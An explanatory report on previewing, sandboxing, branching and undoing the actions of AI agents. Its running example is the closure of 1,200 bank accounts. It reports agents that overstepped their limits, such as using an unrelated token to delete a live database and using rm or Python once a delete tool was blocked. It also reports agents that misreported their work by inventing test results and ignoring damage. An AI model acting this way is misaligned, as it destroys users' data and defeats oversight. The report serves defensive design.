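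The simulation only roughly predicted real performance. Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that Nubank had already deployed. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in between. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions. The simulated customers typically wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Bank staff who read 50 simulated conversations mixed with 50 real ones correctly labelled 35 of the simulated ones, so an agent might also be able to tell them apart.

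In its simulation, Nubank replaced every tool that could change something with a stand-in, so it did not test the bank's back-end behaviour, response times, stored data or side effects. A similar rehearsal of the account closures could show that the agent requests the refund before the deletion, but it would take a real copy of the system to find out that the payment provider rejects refunds to expired cards, or that the deletion also removes the payment history.

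Nubank's results also describe a version of an agent rather than a particular task. They can support a decision to deploy the agent, but a reviewer can't use them to find out which 1,200 accounts it is about to delete.

### Predictions of what an action would change

Software can also predict an action's effects without having the agent go through the task. It gives a model the current state and a proposed action, and the model describes the likely result. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that prediction is attractive because real actions are slow, costly and often hard to undo, and their results become known only afterwards. It also warns that confident but wrong predictions can be worse than none.

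Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested how accurate the predictions are. They gave seven models the full state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's program code. Each model had to predict the tool's response and list every change to the stored data. If *s* is the state before the call, *s*′ the true state after it and Δ̂ the predicted list of changes, the prediction counts as correct only if

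Apply(*s*, Δ̂) = *s*′

that is, if making the predicted changes produces exactly the true result.

The models were right in 99% to 100% of cases when the call changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for a single change and at most 4% for five changes. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference, as they were still right in only 19% to 25% of cases where something changed.

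Wrong predictions often looked right. When four of the models got the changes wrong in cases with at least three changes, they still gave exactly the correct response 50% to 64% of the time. One call recorded the return of a piece of equipment, which required four updates and a new log entry. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the correct response but left out one of the updates and the log entry. Models often left out changes like these, which are the side effects a reviewer most needs to see in a preview. When a call with three or more changes created new records and a model got the result wrong, it left out new records in 68% to 79% of cases.

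The scoring was strict, since a single wrong timestamp made the whole prediction wrong. But values that exist only once the tool runs, such as timestamps, appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of those failures. Repetitive changes were easier to predict. When one call blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, all six models whose answers Liu and colleagues examined predicted the changes correctly. Closing 1,200 accounts is repetitive too, but the balances and linked records differ between accounts. The company also wouldn't have the payment provider's code to give the model.

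A conventional program can make the prediction instead. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) describes software that keeps a model of the world with explicit rules. It tries each tool call on a separate copy of that model and lets the call take effect only if the result breaks no rule. The main example is a simulated medical evacuation. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo notes, and then sends the aircraft across. Each call looks acceptable by itself, but together they misuse the medical marking. The software can block the crossing because it keeps a record of the earlier steps.

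In one experiment, an agent that didn't know the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without this check and in none with it. When the software refused a call, the mission still ended acceptably about four times in five. The experiments were simulated, and the software's model can match a simulated world much more closely than it could match a real company's systems. Kekatos and colleagues also found that the protection fails when the software doesn't cover all the agent's tools or when somebody can forge the evidence it relies on.

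### A preview of the 1,200 account closures

For the account closures, the agent can work out the plan, but an ordinary program should generate the preview from the saved plan file and later execute the plan from that same file. If the agent wrote the preview itself, it might not match the file. The preview could begin with the following totals, with a line for each account underneath.

| Part of the plan | Number | Details |
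|---|---|---|
| Accounts to close | 1,200 | Latest recorded login 26 months ago |
| Balances | 1,200 | €84,000 in total |
| Refunds | 1,260 | €88,500 in total |
| Deletions | 1,200 | Account number on each line |
| Emails | 1,200 | Final text and address on each line |

The reviewer can see at once that there are 60 more refunds than accounts, and that the company would overpay by €4,500. The lines underneath show that 60 customers have two saved payment methods, and that the agent has planned a full refund to both. The agent corrects the plan, and the reviewer approves the new file.

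The plan can't list everything in advance, because nobody knows which refunds will fail. The company could approve the export and the refunds first, then have the program make a new deletion plan covering only customers whose refunds have arrived. The saved files also need protection. HashiCorp warns that Terraform's plan files can contain sensitive data in readable form, and the company's plan file would hold the names, balances and email addresses of 1,200 people.

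The corrected preview could still hide another error. Suppose the database field for the last login records only visits to the website, and 90 of the customers use only the mobile app. Their accounts would look dormant, and every total in the preview would agree. The program would do what the reviewer approved, and 90 people would lose accounts they use every week. The preview can't reveal this because it takes its dates from the same field as the plan. The reviewer would have to compare the list with a separate record of activity, such as recent payments or the app's own logs.

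## Staging environments and branches

A saved plan for closing 1,200 accounts lists the deletions, but it doesn't show what else the database removes along with each account. The company can find out by letting the agent delete the accounts in a copy of the database, where the commands actually run and trigger any automatic rules the plan left out. A reviewer then compares the copy with the original. If the result is right, the company applies the changes to the original. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

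The traditional way to copy a system is to create a staging environment. It runs the same software as the original, so it responds as the original does, unlike a simulated tool. But a full copy of a large system takes time and storage to create, and its data gradually becomes outdated. A branch is a copy that takes less time and storage, so an agent can create one for a single task or even a single attempt. Many branches rely on copy-on-write, a technique that copies data only when it changes.

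### How copy-on-write works

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe BranchFS, a file system that lets an agent try several solutions to a task at once and keep one of them. It works as follows:

1. **Create.** BranchFS makes an empty folder for the branch, called a delta layer. It doesn't copy any files.
2. **Read.** When the agent opens a file, BranchFS looks for it in the delta layer, then in the layers of any parent branches, and finally in the original folder. The agent therefore sees every file although its own layer is still empty.
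3. **Write.** The first time the agent changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the delta layer. All later changes go to that copy.
4. **Delete.** BranchFS leaves the original file alone and puts a marker called a tombstone in the delta layer. When a search meets the tombstone, BranchFS reports that the file doesn't exist.
5. **Commit or abort.** To commit a branch, BranchFS applies its deletions to the parent and then copies the changed files there. To abort, it discards the delta layer, and the parent stays as it was.

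Because the first step copies nothing, it takes about as long for a large folder as for a small one. Wang and Zheng measured 0.292 milliseconds for 100 files and 0.310 for 10,000. A commit takes longer when the agent has changed more. It took 0.3 milliseconds for one kilobyte of changes, 0.5 for 100 kilobytes and 2.1 for a megabyte.

Working inside a branch can be much slower than creating one. The team behind YoloFS, a competing file system, tested BranchFS on a one-gigabyte file and found that writing was about 85% slower than on an ordinary file system. BranchFS also added more than two minutes to a 20-second software build before a bug stopped the test. In Wang and Zheng's own tests, which used a 50-megabyte file and larger blocks of data, writes were slightly faster than normal. They argue that BranchFS is fast enough because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

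In BranchFS, the original is read-only while branches exist, and the first branch to commit invalidates all the others in its group. This prevents conflicts, but also prevents BranchFS from combining the good parts of two attempts. The first attempt to pass a test may not be the best, so the accompanying software library can also run several attempts and commit the one with the highest score.

BranchFS covers only files. Wang and Zheng also propose an addition to Linux that would reliably stop every program started in a discarded branch, but they have not built it.

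### Branching a database

A database may keep millions of records in a few large files, so copying a whole file whenever one record changes would be wasteful. Databases with built-in branching let branches share data in smaller pieces. Neon logs every change, and a new branch marks a position in that log. The branch shares everything before that position and records its own changes after it. Dolt stores data in a tree, and a branch points to the tree's root. When a record changes, Dolt copies only the parts of the tree that lead to it.

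*BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tests how well databases that support branching cope with agents that try many alternatives. The benchmark repeatedly has a program create a branch, change the data, run queries to judge the result and sometimes delete the branch. It measures the total time, the share of it spent managing branches, the storage used and the speed of each kind of operation. The five workloads are software development, tracing the cause of a failure, data cleaning, simulation and Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. An agent could use tree search to decide which warehouse should fulfil each of a company's orders, with a separate branch for each partial plan.

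No database completed all five workloads within the two hours allowed for each. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same laboratory, highlights the 1,000-step tree search. Neon completed 3% of the steps, and DoltgreSQL, the PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt, completed 17%.

Neon and Dolt failed for different reasons. Neon gives every active branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast, but its cloud service allowed only 20 active branches at a time. The search deleted only about a tenth of its branches, so it soon reached the limit. Dolt runs all branches on one server and creates them almost instantly, but reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated. In a separate test, extra branches did not slow Dolt down while only one was in use. When several were in use at once, total read speed stopped rising at four branches because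 they competed for the same processor and disk.

The comparison isn't entirely even because Neon ran as a cloud service, with network delays, while Dolt ran on the testers' own server. It also provides little evidence about tasks that need only one or two branches. Dolt completed the 100-step software development workload and the 200-step data cleaning workload, and both systems completed a smaller version of the whole benchmark. A company that wants to inspect 1,200 account closures before they happen could do so with a single branch. The limits matter more if the agent also searches through many possible ways of doing a task.

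### What 290 reports of file damage have in common

Many agents work directly on a person's own files, without a branch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026, excluding cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent act without asking.) In 207 of the reports, the agent had caused harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

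They traced the causes to the model, the user and the harness, which is the program that carries out the model's tool calls. Many reports had more than one cause.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | It chose the wrong action (130), did not follow instructions (56) or followed an attacker's hidden instructions (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Its safeguards failed (147), or its fixed rules did not suit the task (130) |
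| User | 105 | The user had approved everything in advance (80), or the approval request did not show what the command would do (31) |

Safeguards often failed because they checked the wording of a command instead of its effect. If the harness blocked its own tool for deleting files, the agent could use the "rm" command, and if the harness blocked that too, the agent could delete the files with a line of Python. In 28 reports, the model lost the user's instruction when the harness shortened a long session's context. This problem matters especially for long tasks, and a better model wouldn't solve it because it still couldn't follow an instruction missing from its context.

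The agent also did not report the damage reliably. Where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false claims, such as inventing test results, in another 11%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved an irreversible loss, 29% took a lot of work to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Git would not have recorded all the damage, because 42% of cases affected files outside the agent's project.

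The reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people are more likely to write about a dramatic loss than a small one or an uneventful day. Zhong and colleagues labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. The counts are most useful as a list of ways protection fails.

### A file system that waits for the user

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to address these failures. Like BranchFS, it keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files, but its main purpose is to let the agent and the user inspect those changes. It covers the computer's whole file system rather than one project folder, and it records what each command did to the files, regardless of how the command was worded.

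After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay in a journal, so the user can still see what the agent tried. The agent can't commit its own work, so at the end the user reviews the remaining changes together and either commits or discards them.

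Discarding a branch doesn't undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS also has rules for each file or folder and can pause the agent until the user allows access. The user can save an answer as a lasting rule, which applies no matter which command tries to open the file.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command had a hidden destructive effect. One command was supposed to check the code for errors but deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal.

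In those three cases the original files were still safe because nobody had committed the changes. But the test did not involve people reviewing the changes, so it doesn't show how many users would have noticed the problem. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted folder would be harder to spot among thousands of legitimate changes.

On 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%). Interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4, mainly because the agent no longer needed permission to change files inside the project. These figures count only requests during the task, not the time a user would spend on the final review.

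### Merging the branch into the original

For a database, the final review starts with a diff, a list of the differences between the branch and the original. In the account closures, the diff might show the 1,200 account deletions the company asked for, but also 31,000 deleted rows in the payment history, because the database automatically deletes an account's payment records along with the account. If the company is legally required to keep those records, the reviewer can reject the branch before any real records are deleted.

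Some databases can create branches but can't compare or merge them. Of the production systems that Ang and colleagues examined, only Dolt fully supports both, and Neon supports neither. A company using Neon would have to write its own queries to find the differences, then rerun the approved changes on the original.

The original may also change while the agent is working. BranchFS prevents this by making the original read-only, but a company can't block customer logins and payments for several hours. YoloFS puts the agent's version of each file in place when the user commits, and leaves conflicts between sessions to other tools.

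A common solution is a three-way merge, which compares the branch and the current original with the version from which the branch started. If only one side has changed a record, the merge keeps that change. If both sides have changed the same record in different ways, the software reports a conflict and somebody has to decide which version to keep.

A merge detects a conflict only when both sides have changed the same record. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's account on its branch, but the customer logs in an hour after the branch was created. If the database stores the login time in the account record, the merge reports a conflict because one side deleted the record and the other changed it. If the database stores logins in a separate table, the merge can succeed without a warning and delete the account of someone who has just used it. A database rule that every login must belong to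 an existing account would catch the mistake, but only if the designers had included it.

A clean merge means only that the two sets of changes did not conflict, and either set could still be wrong. If the logins of the 90 customers who use only the mobile app never reached the database that the agent copied, the merge would delete their accounts along with the dormant ones without any conflict.

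The company can reduce the risk from recent logins by making a new branch shortly before the merge. A program repeats the approved deletions on that branch and rechecks which accounts are dormant. If the new diff differs from the approved one, the reviewer needs to review the new diff.

### What PocketOS lost and recovered

A copy protects the original only if the agent can't reach it. PocketOS's agent was working on a task in a separate staging environment when it deleted the live database. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

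Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the agent got from one environment to the other. After running into the credential mismatch, the agent searched for an API token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deleting storage volumes, including the live one. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but they did not stop it.

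Crane blamed Railway for giving every token full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes this. He writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the difference obvious. He and Crane agree that the token could do far more than its job required.

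Crane published his post on 25 April, after PocketOS had restarted from its three-month-old backup but before he knew whether Railway could recover anything. Many early reports relied on the post, so they describe the newer data as permanently lost.

Crane announced about two days after the deletion that PocketOS had recovered its data, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the recovery. Both said the restoration took 30 minutes, but Cooper was counting from his contact with Crane, not from the deletion.

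Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as "apparently in full", but no outside party seems to have checked. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion also made backups look unavailable when they weren't. He doesn't specify which backup Railway used. None of these accounts explains how PocketOS merged the recovered data with the bookings it had reconstructed in the meantime.

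The evidence suggests that PocketOS lost access to three months of records for about two days, and that the rental companies lost working time they could not get back. The deletion was reversible because Railway could restore the data, but PocketOS could not have known this when it began rebuilding its records by hand. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion belongs in R3 (hard to recover) rather than R4. Railway has since changed its API so that customers can undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

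### Keeping the agent inside the copy

PocketOS's staging environment had its own data, but the agent's access was not limited to staging. If the agent had used a token restricted to staging, Railway would have refused its request to delete the live volume, provided PocketOS also kept more powerful tokens where the agent could not read them. A token restricted to managing live web domains could not have deleted the database, but it would still have let the agent disrupt the business.

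YoloFS would not have held back this deletion, because the agent sent the request over the network and Railway deleted the data on its own servers. At most, YoloFS might have stopped the agent from reading the token, if one of the user's rules had covered the file containing it.

Connections between programs can also let an agent's changes reach data outside a branch. Ang and colleagues describe an agent using a Python program connected to a database. If the agent branches only the program, both versions stay connected to the same database, so its experiments change the shared data. If it branches only the database, the program may keep using information it saved from the old version. The agent therefore has to branch both together. BranchFS has a similar gap, since a shortcut inside the branch still leads to the real file if it gives the full path of a file outside the branch.

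Such gaps are easy to overlook. Anthropic reported in 2026 that some of its models had reached real organisations' systems during security evaluations it had wrongly believed were isolated. A company can look for gaps before the task starts by trying to reach the live system from inside the copy, using every credential and network connection available to the agent. Each attempt should fail. A harmless request, such as reading a test record, is a safer test than a deletion.

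For the account closures, the agent should have a credential that works only on the branch. The program that merges the branch needs a credential for the live database, and it should run on a machine the agent can't access. The branch also needs test credentials for the payment provider and the email service. If someone copies the live settings into the branch, the agent's trial run will pay out €84,000 and email 1,200 people. Discarding the branch afterwards won't reverse the payments or emails, because no copy contains the customers' bank accounts or inboxes.

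## Undoing and compensating completed actions

At some point the agent has to act on the real payment provider and email service. The company could let the agent act without checking every action first, then inspect the results while it can still reverse them. A reviewer would see what happened, which may differ from any plan or prediction. This helps only if the action can be reversed and somebody notices the mistake in time.

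### GoEx and checking after the fact

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach with language-model agents. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code for it, and compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking its recipe. They accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

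GoEx, software for carrying out an AI agent's actions, has two safeguards against the risk of running unchecked actions. Undo reverses an action that the user rejects. Damage confinement limits what the agent can do where no undo exists. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not the risk of giving the agent access to a bank account. GoEx confines damage mainly by withholding credentials. If the user's request mentions the messaging service Slack, the agent gets access to Slack and nothing else. It then can't access the bank account, but it could still send the wrong message to the wrong colleague.

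To undo a call to an outside service, GoEx looks in a table of known reversals. If the table has no entry, the language model proposes a reversal, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues say this allows the model to be wrong at most once. Even one error is unacceptable if the call deletes a live database, so developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed there.

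GoEx offers two methods for databases. With "reversal", the change commits at once and the model writes a second command that would undo it. Other users can keep working, but the undo command may be wrong. With "versioning", GoEx keeps the database transaction open until the user decides, then commits it or rolls it back. The database guarantees that this rollback works, but other users may have to wait for the decision.

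GoEx can test a model's method for reversing an action before relying on it. Copying the real database would take too many resources, so the model writes a small imitation based on the database's structure, and GoEx runs the action and its reversal there. One weakness is that the same model writes both the reversal and the test. If the reversal fails to restore the payment history that is deleted along with an account, the imitation may omit that history too, and the faulty reversal will pass. Patil and colleagues built the software but did not measure how often its reversals succeed.

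### Checkpoints and undo logs

Reversing an action exactly requires a record of the earlier state, which can be either a checkpoint or an undo log. A checkpoint is a copy of the whole state at one moment. Restoring it is simple but discards every change made since, including other people's work. An undo log holds only the old value of each thing the agent changed, so a user can reverse one action and keep the rest.

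*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas et al., 2025) applies the idea of an undo log to files. NaSh is a design for a shell (a program for controlling a computer with typed commands) that would accept requests in ordinary language. Unlike BranchFS, it changes the original files immediately and keeps the old versions in a separate layer, called an inverse overlay.

Other programs therefore see the changes at once, and the user can still undo them much later. Being able to undo late matters because someone who never saw the commands may take a long time to notice a mistake. A long history takes up disk space but doesn't slow down reading, since NaSh opens the old layers only when the user wants to restore something. Committing a change in NaSh just means deleting its old versions, like emptying a recycle bin. The software could do this automatically, oldest first, when the disk fills up.

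When an agent's actions are undone, its context needs to be updated too. If a company restores 50 deleted accounts but the agent's context still lists them as deleted, the agent will continue working from false information. *Planarian* (2026) describes software that saves restorable versions of an agent's local and remote environment. After a rollback, the software also gives the agent information about the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts.

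### Sagas and the order of compensation

A payment provider won't let a customer's agent rewind its records, so a task that involves several organisations needs compensation instead of rollback. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out a general form of this in 1987, which they called a saga. They split a long transaction into smaller transactions *T*₁ to *T*ₙ. Each one commits by itself and comes with a compensating transaction, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If everything works, the system runs

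*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

and if the task fails after step *j* has committed, it runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Suppose a company refunds a customer's balance, deletes the account, and then finds it should have kept the account. It must restore the account before cancelling the refund, because otherwise the returned money has no account to go to.

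A programmer who writes a saga knows its steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore work out the order from a log. Their software does the following:

1. It records every tool call before the call runs, and adds the result afterwards.
2. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
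3. If that doesn't help, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
4. If that fails too, it works out from the log which completed calls depended on which, and puts the dependent ones first.
5. For each of these calls, it finds the compensating tool and the inputs that tool needs. Cancelling a flight, for example, requires the confirmation number that the booking returned.
6. It runs the compensations in order. If one of them fails, it stops and reports the error.
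7. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context.

Developers can list which tools compensate for which, or a tool's maker can name the compensating tool in the original tool's MCP description. If neither does, a language model looks for a compensating tool.

If the software finds no compensating tool, it treats the original call as having had no side effects. This default is dangerous because an email tool usually has no counterpart that recalls a sent email, so the software could skip 1,200 sent emails and still report a complete rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible.

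### Preparing the inverse before the action

Nobody can write a command that brings back a deleted database unless somebody saved its contents first. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, therefore require a way back to exist before each change. Every tool that changes something has three parts:

- **Prepare** runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the reversal will need. Before a command that deletes a database, it saves the database's structure and all its rows.
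- **Execute** carries out the action.
- **Reverse** is a complete script that restores the earlier state. The software can run it at any time without consulting the model.

The software keeps the saved material in a temporary folder until the agent's session commits, then deletes it. A company that wants to inspect the work later would have to keep the folder until the inspection is over.

Some tools, such as those that send outside email or make payments, cannot have a reverse script. CoAgent marks these tools as unrecoverable and delays calls to them. It assigns every agent a place in a fixed order at the start, so it can make each agent wait to use an unrecoverable tool until all the agents ahead of it have finished.

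Lyu and colleagues fixed the order so that several agents could work on one live system at the same time. In their main example, one agent repairs services that run a faulty version of a program while another sets up a test copy of one of those services. The second agent copies the faulty version just before the first agent fixes it. Both report success, but the test copy is still faulty. CoAgent notifies the second agent that something it relied on has changed, and the agent corrects only the affected setting. If an agent makes a change after agents behind it in the order have already changed the same thing, CoAgent can run the reverse scripts for their changes, apply the late change and then reapply theirs.

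The CoAgent evaluation consisted of ten runs on each of ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict. When the agents worked without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state they could have reached by working one after the other. With CoAgent, the results were about 5% worse than with one agent at a time, but the work went 1.4 times as fast. In the five CoAgent runs that failed, an agent had received the notification but wrongly decided that it didn't matter.

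In a separate test on 71 cloud-maintenance tasks, a second agent wrote tools as they were needed. All 12 tools that could change something had a reverse script that ran. Many changes in such systems are easy to reverse, though. For example, undoing a change to the number of running copies only requires the old number.

### Undo deadlines

An action that can be reversed now may not be reversible later. Gyawali and colleagues propose that each online service offer an "undo" function alongside the normal one and include an "undo context" in each reply, containing the information needed to reverse the call and any limits on doing so. For example, one service might allow a reversal for an hour, while another might reverse the action but keep the fee.

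When a service relies on other services, it would combine their limits and pass on the earliest deadline:

*d* = min(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ)

Suppose the payment provider lets the company cancel a refund within 24 hours, and the database keeps deleted accounts for 30 days. The company then has 24 hours to reverse an account closure completely. A reviewer who returns to work on Monday could still restore an account closed on Friday morning, but could no longer cancel the refund.

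Railway's 48-hour window for restoring deleted volumes shows that a provider can offer a deadline for undoing an action, but the usual tool descriptions have no field for one. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools reachable through the official MCP registry in July 2026. The standard hints have no field for how to compensate for a call or how to check whether it took effect. Although 74.0% of the tools set at least one hint, the hints convey little. The hint about destructive actions was set for 65.8% of the tools but was meaningful for only 12.9%, because it doesn't apply to tools that only read. A tool may well have an undo function that its description doesn't mention, but an agent that relies on the hints won't find it.

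### Tests of STRATUS, SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation

Undo can also let an agent try risky repairs. STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, repairs faults in cloud services. According to the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), STRATUS has separate agents to detect, diagnose and repair faults. Under its "no-regression" rule, a repair may not leave the system worse than before. If a repair fails, STRATUS can roll the system back to a safe state.

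The rule makes repeated attempts much less dangerous, because a bad first repair doesn't become the starting point for the second. However, the rollback has to work, and the software has to detect that the system has become worse. A crashed server is easy to detect, but every technical measurement might still look healthy after 90 accounts are wrongly closed.

On two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents built for this work. That ratio doesn't show whether the repair rate rose from, say, 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, or how much of the improvement came from rollback. The survey lists several other maintenance agents in commercial use, but its evidence for STRATUS comes only from benchmarks.

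*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to tasks that several agents plan and carry out together, pairing every operation with a compensating one. According to Perera and colleagues, a model first writes a full plan and then turns it into a program, with the compensations stacked so that the most recent one runs first. Their own software instead waits until something goes wrong.

They compared the two, along with an ordinary agent, on simulated customer service. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

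| Service | Ordinary agent | SagaLLM | Robust Agent Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |

These success rates include cases where the agent gave up and handed the customer to a human without leaving unwanted changes. This matters for the telecom tasks, where SagaLLM completed only 2% of the work and Robust Agent Compensation completed 99%.

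In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking was rigged to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. Robust Agent Compensation succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. When Perera and colleagues switched to the stronger model GPT-5.4, all the systems failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to compare the systems, but the failures suggest that agents can't yet reliably complete even a short chain of compensations.

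The comparison may also be unfair to SagaLLM, because Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to work and tested a version they had repaired themselves. In one test without a spending limit, this version went through ten rounds of replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. On a live system, each would have been a real cancellation or payment, so recovery software also needs limits on its own actions.

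Such tests remain uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the cycle of storing, using and correcting that information.

### Eight ways the effects can go wrong

Sagas assume that the system knows which steps took effect, but an agent may not know this. If a payment provider sends the money but its reply gets lost, the agent sees the same error it would see if the payment had never happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 business workflows and 36 faults, uses a case like this to separate an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover.

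Trofimov and Novikov list this problem among eight anomalies in which the overall result is wrong even though every tool may work correctly. The examples here come from the account closures.

| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One operation takes effect twice | The provider's reply gets lost, the agent tries again, and the customer gets two refunds |
| Missing effect | The task finishes although a required effect never happened | The agent assumes that a refund went through and deletes the account |
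| Orphaned compensation | The system compensates for an action without knowing whether it happened | The company charges a customer to recover a refund that may never have arrived |
| Uncompensated residue | An abandoned task leaves an effect behind | The company calls off the closures, but some refunds have already settled |
| Premature effect | An effect that may not last becomes visible too early | A customer reads that the account is closed, and then a reviewer rejects the closure |
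| Contaminated work | Finished work relies on an effect that the system later withdraws | Another agent sends out a financial report that includes refunds the company then cancels |
| Conflicting effects | Two separate tasks change the same thing in no agreed order | One agent closes an account while another reopens it |
| Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction outlasts the effect that caused it | A customer moves to a competitor before the company restores the account |

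The first three anomalies in the table all begin with an unknown outcome. The agent can retry, continue or compensate, but each of these is wrong in some cases. Waiting is safe but leaves the task unfinished. The tool therefore has to make it safe for the agent to proceed. It can accept an identifier with each request, so that a repeated refund has no further effect, or it can let the agent check whether the first refund went through. A compensating tool can also do this check itself and take back the money only if it was paid.

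Trofimov and Novikov compared six existing systems with the list and found that none covers all eight anomalies. They found that Robust Agent Compensation partially protects against leftover effects but not against the three problems of unknown outcomes, because it retries failed calls without such identifiers. None of the six systems prevents phantom compensation.

The list of eight anomalies leaves out planning mistakes, such as booking a trip to the wrong city. An agent could close the accounts of 90 active customers without causing any of the eight. Reliable undo doesn't detect that an agent misunderstood its instructions, but it gives a reviewer more time to notice.

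### When a restore erases or contradicts later work

Simply restoring an earlier state can destroy other people's later changes, as Waghmare and Sufi found with files and database tables. NaSh could detect the most direct conflicts by giving each file a version number. If the number has changed since the agent's edit, somebody else has edited the file, and the software can let the user decide what to do.

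Version numbers don't reveal indirect conflicts. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks up three people's calendars, proposes meeting times and sends invitations for one of those times. The calendar data then turns out to be old. The software can easily roll back and repeat the lookup, but the invitations still name a time that may not suit anyone.

DART therefore checks whether a completed later step has used the result of the failed one. If so, it runs the whole task again instead of rolling back only the failed step. It handled every such case correctly in tests across three areas of work, while simply restoring a saved state failed. People had to describe in advance what each step reads and produces, and which effects it may roll back. Running the task again also doesn't remove the first invitations from anyone's inbox, so the assistant would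 still have to send a correction.

An alternative is to record dependencies as the work happens. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes logging everything that each agent reads and writes, and shows the need for this with a programming task shared by several agents. When the agents ran in parallel and the software controlled only the order of their subtasks, they finished about 40% sooner, but some overwrote others' changes or relied on code that another agent had removed. Given the failed run, the planner produced a plan that respected these dependencies. It worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the agents one by one.

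Such a log can cover only the agents and systems that take part in it. It would show that a second agent had used the list of closed accounts, but not that a customer had read about the closure and opened an account elsewhere. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that compensation cannot extend to such reactions. The only protection against them is to control who can see an effect before it is final.

### Reversing several systems together

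Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, then finds that the flight is non-refundable. Each company did what the agent asked, but the customer has paid €900 for a flight and has no hotel.

The agent could have avoided this by asking for both prices before booking anything. When it can't know the outcome in advance, both companies would have to let it reserve first and confirm later. Software that coordinates the two bookings cannot by itself guarantee that either both go through or neither does. If it crashes between two irreversible bookings, it may be unable to complete the second or cancel the first.

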